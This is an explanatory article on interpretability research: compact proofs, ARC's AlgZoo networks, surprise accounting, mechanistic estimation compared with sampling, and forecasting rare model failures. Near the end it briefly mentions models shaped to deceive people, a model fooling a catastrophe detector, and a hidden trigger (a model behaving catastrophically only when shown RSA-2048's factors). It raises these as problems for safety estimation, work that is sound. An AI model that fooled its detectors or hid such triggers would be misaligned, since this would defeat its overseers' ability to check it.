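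The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network, even though Wu and colleagues agree that it describes individual neurons correctly. It leaves out too much about how the neurons work together, and Wu and colleagues may also have been too pessimistic when they translated it into a proof. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a loose bound is against it.

Interventions had not settled whether the networks used the coset algorithm. Stander's team altered parts of their networks and got results consistent with it. But Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that could not have been using the algorithm, and those results were also consistent with it.

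### Addition as the area under a curve

The hardest parts of a network to explain compactly are layers of neurons that apply nonlinear functions such as ReLU. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one such layer in transformers that add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. These networks represent numbers as angles. They first average the representations of the two inputs, which gives half the angle of the sum. A layer of 512 neurons then doubles this angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling by trying every input, without explaining how the neurons do it.

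Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve. For a candidate answer c, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The result is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes the area of one narrow rectangle under the curve. The weights fit this account closely. The angle in a neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights, as the formula requires.

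Because the curve is never steeper than 2, a narrow rectangle cannot differ much from the area it replaces. This makes it possible to bound the error in a number of steps proportional to 512 + 59, without going through all 3,481 pairs of inputs. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%.

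Some of this gap again comes from errors that cancel. The rectangles overestimate the area where they overlap and underestimate it where they leave spaces, but Yip and colleagues found no efficient way to calculate how much these errors cancel. Their bound also applies only to the calculation in this layer and does not prove how often the whole network is right.

The same structure appeared in many other networks. Of 151 trained networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Each frequency used by each of these 100 networks was checked as a separate case, and the error was below 10% in 82% of them. The median bound for these cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that does not use the integral.

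Yip and colleagues also found that a weak signal that could easily pass for noise has a function. Most neurons respond slightly to a second frequency, usually twice their main one. For certain pairs of inputs, the integral alone gives the right answer only a small lead, and the second frequency increases it. Some of what looks like noise may therefore be structure that nobody has found yet.

### When a longer description gives a shorter argument

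An explanation can be longer than the network and still shorten the argument about it. Suppose someone rewrites a network in terms of many more features, only a few of which are active at a time. The list of features and connections may be longer than the list of weights, but there is less to calculate for each input because most features are inactive. Gross described this to Filan as a decompression of the network that still compresses the trace.

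In the same interview, Gross outlined a way to use it for proofs about larger models. The plan starts with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers together. The proof includes a list of the active features for every text in a dataset. From this list, a program calculates how well the model would perform if the features described it perfectly. The program then calculates how far the real model could depart from that description. To avoid doing this for every text, it checks each feature and how much each pair of features interacts, then adds up the possible errors. The plan depends on features having little effect on one another, and Gross expected that some parts of a network would need checks on groups of three or more.

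With n features, checking every pair takes roughly n² runs of the model. For a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, this is less work than brute force (running the model on every token) only if n is below about 3 million. Bushnaq mentions a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million features. A crosscoder of that size would require about 256 trillion runs, more than 25 times as many as brute force, unless researchers could skip the pairs that never occur together.

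## How large a network has been fully understood?

Researchers would have to be able to explain much smaller networks completely before anyone could carry out such a plan on GPT-4. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a test of how close they are. It contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They also put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights but failed to fully understand it.

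These results depend on an unusually strict definition of a full explanation. For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, one worked out from the weights rather than generalised from a sample of test runs. Such an estimate can be as crude as guessing 10% because the network chooses between ten answers. ARC therefore uses a method called surprise accounting to tell when an explanation is finished.

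### Counting coincidences in bits

An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row carry 10 bits. A good explanation makes a network's performance less surprising, but it may rely on coincidences of its own. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* therefore adds the two together:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

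The example in that post is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves process the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

A simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND, and it lowers the remaining surprise to 256 × log2(4/3), or about 106 bits. Describing the pattern in how the NOT gates are arranged takes another 15 bits and removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise, so the total stays at about 107.

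Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Combined with the earlier pattern, this means that the halves always give opposite results. One of them is therefore always true, so the final OR gate always outputs true. This explanation takes 23 bits (1 for the final gate, 15 for the NOT gates and 7 for the other pairs of gates) and leaves no surprise.

ARC judges whether an explanation's total surprise is low enough by comparing it with the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For example, if only one in a million random settings of the weights did as well as the trained network, training would have supplied about 20 bits. An explanation gives full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than this number. Training then accounts for all the remaining coincidences, and there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

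If a network has memorised a set of unrelated facts, this standard accepts a table of those facts as an explanation, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. It doesn't require a proof. ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks, so its researchers assume that the parts of a network don't interact in any special way until someone points out an interaction. People reason the same way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. On the Max-of-K network from the work on compact proofs, this approach gave estimates that were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds.

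### A network with ten weights

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and use the same weights at every step. At each step, every hidden neuron combines the new number with the previous activations of all the hidden neurons and applies ReLU. After the last number, the network gives each position a score, and its answer is the position with the highest score. A network with d hidden neurons that reads n numbers has d + d² + nd weights.

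| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handmade network | Fully understood, according to ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The 10-weight network picks the wrong number about once in 13,000 pairs when both numbers come from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero. To explain this rate, ARC's researchers first rescaled the neurons so that the input weights became 1 and −1, which doesn't change what the network computes. They then looked at the difference between its two scores, which is ax − by for inputs x and y, where a and b are positive. This difference should be positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger.

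The values of a and b depend on which neurons are active, and this divides the pairs (x, y) into six wedge-shaped regions around (0, 0). The line x = y runs through only two of them. In the other four, knowing whether a or b is larger is enough to determine the sign of ax − by. For example, in one region y is larger than x, both are positive, and b is larger than a, so ax − by is negative.

In the two regions on the line, a and b have to be almost equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network makes its mistakes in the thin slivers between the lines x = y and ax = by. Every direction from (0, 0) is equally likely, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle, about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate from random samples would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

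ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for whether a or b is larger in each of the four regions away from the line.
- 22 bits for the near-equality of a and b in the two regions on the line, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. This count seems slightly too high because it includes four repeated checks. In the four regions away from the line, only one hidden neuron is active at the end, so the ratio of a to b is the size of a weight that the researchers had already compared with 1. Without the repeated checks, the total would be 36 bits.

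ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, because making a and b almost equal probably took work during training. ARC has not measured that optimisation. The only firm limit is that training cannot supply more bits than the weights can hold, which is 320 bits for this network at 32 bits per weight.

### Why checking every region stops working

ARC's researchers explained the 10-weight network by going through its regions almost one by one. They would not count this as full understanding for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Each number in the sequence makes a recurrent network one step deeper. The 10-weight network has two regions after one number (positive and negative) and six after two. If the count kept tripling, the network would have 39,366 regions after ten numbers, and a network with more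 neurons could have far more.

The 432-weight network takes up 13,824 bits at 32 bits per weight. An explanation that uses one bit for each of 39,366 regions would therefore contain more surprise than training could account for, even if every check were correct. It would also take much more work than running the network on random sequences and counting the mistakes.

ARC does not consider checking every region adequate for the 32-weight network because the network is too deep. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. In a perfect version of the 10-weight network, for example, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the roles of the two neurons. The regions therefore form mirror-image pairs, and checking one region in a pair also covers the other. In a trained network, the paired regions match only roughly.

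The researchers made two estimates of the 32-weight network's accuracy, each using a different set of symmetries, and one takes more computation than the other. The estimates were roughly as efficient as random sampling. The researchers are less sure that they fully understand this network than they are about the 10-weight one.

### What the neurons of the 432-weight network do

For the 432-weight network, ARC's researchers looked for features in the activations instead. They found that neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated circuit that tracks the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' previous activations, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the sequence 3, 1, 5, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 3 and 3, while neuron 4 takes the values 3, 0 and 2. Their final sum is 5, the largest number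 in the sequence.

Three more neurons build on this circuit. Neuron 7 measures how far the newest number falls below the largest so far. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number just before the newest, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. Leaving out a number is useful for this task because the maximum drops to the second-largest number when the largest is left out. In the sequence 3, 8, 5, the maximum stays at 8 without the 3 or the 5, but drops to 5 without the 8.

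These five neurons are easy to analyse because most of their incoming weights are close to zero, while most of the other eleven have many strong connections. The researchers also treated weights as exactly 0, 1 or −1 and did not work out the effect of these approximations, which grows as the neurons become more complex. As a result, they cannot deduce the network's 95.3% accuracy from their findings.

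This network's accuracy is easy to measure, since a test on 10,000 random sequences would typically come within about 0.2 percentage points of it. But ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to deduce the accuracy of this network, or of most of the larger ones in AlgZoo, as efficiently as sampling can measure it, and full understanding would be even harder.

### Why a handmade network is not an explanation

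For all three tasks, ARC's researchers used what they had learned to design networks that did better than the trained ones. The handmade 10-weight network is the simplest, with every weight either 1 or −1. Its two hidden neurons compute y − x and x − y, and ReLU replaces the negative one with zero. One score is then always y − x and the other x − y, so the network is never wrong.

This handmade design shows how two neurons can do the task without error, but not why the trained network fails on one in 13,000 pairs. Those failures depend on how closely a and b agree in the trained weights.

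The difference is greater for sequences of ten numbers. The handmade network uses 22 hidden neurons to calculate ten maxima, each leaving out one number. The trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, so it can't contain the same set, and the researchers did not find handmade counterparts for most of them. The two networks probably also fail for different reasons. The maxima that ARC found in the trained network never fall below zero, so they cannot identify the second-largest number when it is negative, which happens in 1.1% of random sequences. This could account for at most about a quarter of the trained network's errors, but for most of the handmade network's errors if its maxima work in the same way.

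Other research on recurrent networks also suggests that good performance is weak evidence of how a network works. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of networks and found that those that perform a task equally well can have very different internal solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, steered training away from the usual solutions to some standard tasks and found alternatives that sometimes did better on difficult or unfamiliar inputs.

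### Later attempts

Two readers of ARC's post on the forum LessWrong tried to explain the 432-weight network and reported their progress in the comments. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The signals these neurons receive from the previous step are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% in some subsets of the data. The reader had not looked at ten of the other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

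The other reader, Martin Keane, found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. He also found that accuracy rose to 100% when he replaced every number except the two largest with zero. On these simplified sequences, he could see much of the mechanism. The activations follow a spiral from step to step, and the network reads the position from their angle. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest or the second-largest number came first.

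But the network makes no mistakes on the simplified sequences. To explain why its overall accuracy is 95.3% rather than 100%, someone would have to work out how the other eight numbers interfere.

Another commenter asked whether Keane could use his account to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing from the weights the correlations he had observed in the network's runs. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once these are known, the steps after the two large numbers reduce to a single linear calculation, which differs for each of the 90 possible pairs of positions. He was not sure this was what the commenter wanted, and he did not give an accuracy estimate in his comments.

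ARC's later progress was with untrained networks. The methods in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* beat random sampling, but they rely on the weights being random. Training adds structure that an estimate has to take into account. In a 2026 overview of the research, an ARC researcher wrote that the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. He thought that good toy examples would help greatly and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

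### Is the standard too strict?

Most researchers mean less than this when they say that they understand a network. In 2026, Bau Lab set a puzzle about small transformers that find the largest number in a list, and asked for a clear notebook that used plots to walk the reader through the algorithm. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* recounts an earlier challenge, in which Stephen Casper asked people to find the secret rule that a transformer had learned. He marked the problem as solved, with an asterisk, after two researchers made a strong case that finding pseudocode for the rule was not feasible.

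Researchers understand much of the far larger Max-of-K network, if the standard is a clear walkthrough. The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. The Max-of-K network has a single attention layer, while the 432-weight network applies ReLU ten times in a row, so approximation errors can build up over more steps.

ARC's standard is also more lenient in one way, because humans don't have to be able to understand the explanation. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. The standard concerns only a network's average performance on a given input distribution, so a full explanation can ignore inputs that never occur.

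ARC suspects that confusion about what "explanation" means is one reason why researchers have put more effort into partly understanding huge networks than into fully understanding small ones. Researchers can use a count in bits to tell whether they have finished explaining a network. Such a check is useful because an explanation can seem finished when it isn't, as the incomplete early accounts of the group-operation networks show.

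ARC also argues that because language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, anyone who hopes to explain a language model fully would practically have to explain these networks first. This is plausible but not certain, because larger networks are not always harder to explain. People understand the handmade network for ten numbers, which has 726 weights, far better than the trained one, which has 432. A language model might also have enough weights to use a simpler method, though training does not guarantee this.

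The main reason for demanding a numerical estimate is safety. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director points out that nobody can analyse GPT-5.6's mechanism to predict how often it will solve a simple kind of maths problem. People can only run it and count. Without knowing why a model succeeds, they cannot tell what change in its inputs would make it fail. The director thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for all such behaviour, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

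## Can an analysis predict behaviour with less work than running the network?

Running a model and counting its failures takes a long time when the failures are rare. An analysis of the weights would help only if it took less work, and according to one well-known argument, no such shortcut exists for many systems.

Stephen Wolfram developed this argument in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), largely from experiments with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that follow an eight-bit rule. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. This rule has a shortcut, because a cell will be 1 after 1,024 steps if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right is 1 in the starting row. Wolfram found no comparable shortcut for rule 30, which looks just as simple. He called such processes computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can learn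 the result with much less work than carrying out every step. He claimed that they are common, though failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists.

Peter Park used this idea to argue against interpretability in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022). If a capable network is computationally irreducible, people cannot predict its behaviour from its weights with less work than running it. The argument is strongest when the goal is to predict a single exact output. A language model's answer to a long prompt may depend on most of its arithmetic, and an analysis that always gave the exact answer might have to repeat most of that arithmetic.

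Many safety questions are about averages, such as how often a model fails, and an average can be easy to predict even when single results are not. Rule 30 is an example. It gives each cell the value of its left neighbour, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. Suppose fair coin tosses set the starting row. After t steps, a cell has the starting value of the cell t places to its left, possibly flipped. Whether it flips depends only on other tosses, so the result is also a fair coin toss, and the cell is 1 for exactly half of all starting rows. This argument works for any t, whereas predicting the cell for one particular starting row may take all t steps.

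Irreducibility can still make some averages hard to predict, because an average may depend on many calculations that have no common pattern.

### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on randomly sampled inputs. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.5 percentage points, however complicated the network is. But a million runs would probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in a billion runs.

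ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that a mechanistic estimate, one worked out from the structure of the network, can always do at least as well. The post calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator G. For every choice of weights θ, there should be an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times that of the weights. For every tolerance ε, three conditions should then hold:

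1. G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. G's error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)], where M(x) is the network's output for the input x, E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance.
3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² random runs. For ε = 0.01, G must therefore match the accuracy of 10,000 runs in roughly the time they would take.

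Random sampling meets the first two conditions on average, so the principle would be trivial without the third. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but usually explains it as a rule against assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

For example, suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs and a rough analysis of its weights gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for the inputs it had checked, which gives 100/2^20, or about 0.0001. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist, and the estimator needs that explanation to reach the right answer.

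### Why the aim is to match sampling

The argument for the principle is that if an average is far from what a simple analysis predicts, something must cause the difference. ARC illustrates this with a circuit that turns 100 random bits into one bit. A simple analysis predicts that the output is 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling about 10,000 runs would reveal the difference. The circuit has 2^100 possible inputs, which is too many for a gap of one percentage point to arise by chance, so an explanation could describe what causes the gap.

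An estimate of how often a circuit outputs 1 can be wrong because different parts of the circuit use the same inputs. The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 for one eighth of its input combinations, but an analysis that treats its two halves as independent gives one sixteenth. An explanation that includes both halves' dependence on x₂ can correct the estimate.

Alternatively, only ten of the 100 bits may matter, and the circuit may happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to list those ten bits, and the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations.

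Those 1,024 results have no pattern to exploit, so they are an irreducible remainder. If the estimator has time for only 512 runs, the best it can do is check 512 different combinations and assume that half of the others give 1. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. Because such cases exist, ARC aims only to match sampling in general. Its researchers hope that a mechanistic method that never does worse than sampling would do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

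The broader conjecture is that a mechanistic method can match any method of estimation if it has a record of how training or some other process selected the weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, acknowledge that this conjecture is bold. If it is true, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

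### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

The version of the principle above has a loophole. The explanation could simply contain the correct average, and the estimator would only have to copy it. To prevent this, ARC divides the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to find the average over x for a random context, but it has to use the same explanation for every context. The second condition becomes

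E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]],

where E_c is the average over contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over x in one context.

A context of 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values, far too many for the explanation to list an answer for each, so it has to contain something more general about how the network works. But the estimator doesn't have to be accurate in every context, because a context might be a computer program that the network runs, and no explanation written beforehand could cover every program.

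An explanation is also of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the principle. A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm turns the same seed into an explanation. The explaining algorithm's running time may be at most a constant multiple of the training time. Because it has the seed, it can follow the training and record structure as it develops. If the constant were 1, a developer who spent $100 million on training would spend another $100 million on the explanation. ARC considers this a small price for avoiding a catastrophe, but nobody has such an explaining algorithm for a language model.

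Neither version requires the estimator to check that the explanation is true. Training may have tried many sets of weights and kept one whose average is unusually high by chance. An algorithm that follows the training can report the high average but may have no short proof of it. Checking such claims would multiply the running time by a factor as large as the number of bits in the weights, and ARC doubts this is feasible.

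### Three conditions that each hold once in a million

These estimates are mainly meant to make catastrophic failures rarer. In the scheme ARC describes, a detector labels each output of a model as catastrophic or not. One process searches for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely, and another trains the model to make catastrophes less likely. Both processes need an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and running the model on random inputs is too slow a way to get that estimate when catastrophes are rare.

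Suppose researchers discover from the detector's internals that it labels an output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and work out from the structure of the model and its inputs that the conditions are independent. If each condition holds for one input in a million, all three hold together with a probability of 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Finding one case by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs, or about 31,700 years at a million runs per second. The researchers can instead estimate each condition's probability separately. A million runs per condition would take three seconds in total, but the estimate would be rough because each condition would occur only about once. With 100 million runs per condition, the typical error for each probability would be about 10%, and the whole calculation would take five minutes.

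The result depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If a quirk of the network made all three hold together for one input in a billion, the true probability would be a billion times higher than the estimate. The original 3 million runs would almost certainly not include such an input, so the researchers would have to rule out the quirk from the structure of the network.

A person can easily understand an explanation based on three conditions, but ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far too complicated for anyone to understand fully. It envisages explanations in a formal language that only a program would use, which might be as long as the network and as hard to read. The principle limits the work of using an explanation and, in the train-and-explain version, the work of finding it, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation will be smaller than the network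 or that a person could follow it.

### Estimates for random networks

So far, the clearest results are for untrained networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer passes its activations only to the next. Their method uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

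For a single neuron, the calculation is short. If a neuron has two independent standard normal inputs with weights of 3 and 4, their weighted sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. After ReLU, the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Averaging ten thousand random runs would estimate this number to within about 0.03.

In later layers, the activations are correlated and no longer normally distributed. Wu and colleagues describe them with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. Their method, cumulant propagation, estimates the network's average output without running any inputs through it. It starts with the cumulants of the input and uses each layer's weights to estimate the cumulants of the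 next layer, continuing until it reaches the output.

The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order, so the method has to stop at some maximum order K. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants and almost 17 million third-order ones, including repetitions. For a fixed number of layers, the squared error from stopping at order K falls in proportion to 1/n^K as the layer width n increases.

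Wu and colleagues proved that, when the required error ε is small enough, the fastest version of their method takes time proportional to n/ε² on a network of width n, whereas sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The advantage therefore grows with width. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but they also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when K was 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. In the current software, a small fraction of the operations takes up most of the running time.

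The method was also good at estimating rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it outputs 1 if a signal exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around 1.8 in a million. In 99 out of 100 attempts, that many random runs would not include a single case, and in the remaining attempt they would typically include one, giving an estimate 100 times too high.

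### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd organised the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods for estimating the average activations of neurons in deep random networks. Each entry is a program that receives a network's weights and makes these estimates with limited arithmetic. According to AIcrowd, the ranking depends on accuracy for the final layer. The rules allow sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

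| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Apparently cumulant propagation combined with trained networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Mostly variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Submissions close on 17 October 2026 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports the Phase 1 result and says that the organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. The fourth column shows why this might work. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for L hidden layers. If so, the limit on the error for K = 3 is 512 times lower in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. The organisers still expect 16 layers to be challenging.

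*A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey that a participant wrote with the help of a language model, reports that one team measured the third-order version of the method as 46 times better than sampling at a depth of four layers but only 1.3 times better at 32, where it was also unstable. The team found that an error in the estimated averages passes from layer to layer without shrinking, so the errors of all 32 layers add up.

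One successful entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), replaced random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread directions that does not depend on the network. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and only the input's direction is hard to average over. The entry scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. According to the census, the set contains 66,048 directions, and another team found the same set independently.

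Analysis also helped when combined with sampling. Another team used a quick calculation to sort neurons into those that are almost always inactive, those that are almost always active and those that could be either, then concentrated its sampling on the uncertain ones. This entry had the lowest error in the census before adjustment for the amount of arithmetic. But the census covers only published methods, and the top entries in the public ranking had errors roughly 100 times lower. Their creators had not explained how they worked, and the final ranking uses new networks to penalise entries that fit only the public ones.

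Phase 1 shows that depth can eliminate most of the advantage of the best published mechanistic method, even in untrained networks. This does not refute the matching sampling principle, because a better method may exist. Wu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

### From random weights to trained ones

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their high-order cumulants have little effect, but training can increase their effect. ARC has studied networks with one very wide hidden layer and trained output weights, and notes that in the worst case the high-order cumulants might be the largest. The method would then discard the most important cumulants.

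For these networks, the explanation would contain tables of numbers that describe the network's output as a polynomial in its inputs. ARC's researchers believe that an algorithm could learn these tables during training. The estimator would then have to add up an infinite series based on them. In 2025, the researchers could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but they were still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases. For AlgZoo's trained recurrent networks, ARC's estimates have matched sampling only on networks with up to 32 weights.

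Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network. A student network with 8 neurons per layer learned to imitate a teacher with random weights and 16 neurons per layer, using an estimate of its average error instead of examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with the same amount of arithmetic. They suggest the estimates may have become less accurate as the student's weights became less random. Treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part might solve this, but they left that to future work.

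Nobody knows yet what form the explanation of a trained network should take. ARC's best guess is that it should be some kind of compression. For AlphaZero, it might start with the short training recipe and then list longer programs that each produce the network in less time. An estimator could use whichever program can run in the time available.

### Rare failures in language models

Existing methods for predicting rare failures in language models still run the model. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two approaches on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for this bias. Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or output scores, and uses it to estimate how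 often the rare output would occur. Both approaches gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the best.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each of many prompts would produce a harmful response, and found that the highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of prompts. They could use this trend to forecast failures from a small test to up to 1,000 times as many prompts.

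Forecasts like this depend on untested prompts following the same trend as tested ones. They can't predict a failure that has a separate trigger, such as a password. ARC gives the harder example of a model that behaves catastrophically only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factorised. No feasible number of random prompts would include these factors, and importance sampling would first have to find them. A mechanistic estimate could in principle detect the part of the network that checks for them.

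### Objections and replies

Several contestants wanted the challenge to use trained networks, which are the real goal. ARC's researchers replied that trained networks still contain the disorder of random ones, along with the structure that training adds. They think interpretability research often stops where "messy" things happen, and nobody can tell whether the mess matters. They want to analyse a random network reliably and then follow each change that training makes. This is a reason to study random networks first, but it does not show that the same methods will work after training.

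Another difficulty is that nobody has a formula for the prompts people send to a language model. ARC proposes learning about the inputs from examples while still analysing the network mechanistically. For instance, if the inputs are known to follow a normal distribution with an unknown average, the examples can supply the average and the estimator can calculate the rest. ARC justifies treating the inputs differently from the network on the grounds that training may have shaped the weights to look good to people, or even to deceive them, whereas natural data has not been optimised in this way. This argument is less convincing for prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

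An accurate estimate also depends on a good definition of failure. A capable model might fool the detector, which would make a low estimated probability of catastrophe misleading. ARC hopes to recognise cases in which an output looks safe for an unusual reason, but this research is mostly on hold, and one ARC researcher admits that he cannot begin to explain how the method would work.

The most fundamental objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than can be learned from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's researchers accept this, which is partly why they plan to monitor training and record structure before anything can hide it. Their plan would not help people who have only the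 finished weights, including most users of openly released models.

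## How hard is it to find an explanation, and is there only one?

Anyone who has only a network's trained weights has to search them for an explanation, and the search can be enormous even if a short explanation exists. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each head is either part of the circuit behind a particular behaviour or not, so there are 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, possible sets of heads. Checking a billion sets per second would take about 7 × 10^26 years. Researchers often look for individual connections instead of whole heads, which makes the search even larger. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes this version, in which each connection is either in the circuit or not.

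A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. A pack of 144 numbered cards has more than 10^249 possible orders, but you can sort it with about a thousand comparisons because each one rules out many orders at once. Whether the search for a circuit has a similar shortcut is a question for complexity theory, the study of how much work a problem requires.

### How computer scientists classify hard problems

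Computer scientists usually consider a problem manageable if it has a polynomial-time method, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a method takes n³ steps on a problem of size n, doubling n multiplies the steps by eight. The work of searching through every subset of a network's components grows much faster, doubling with each added component.

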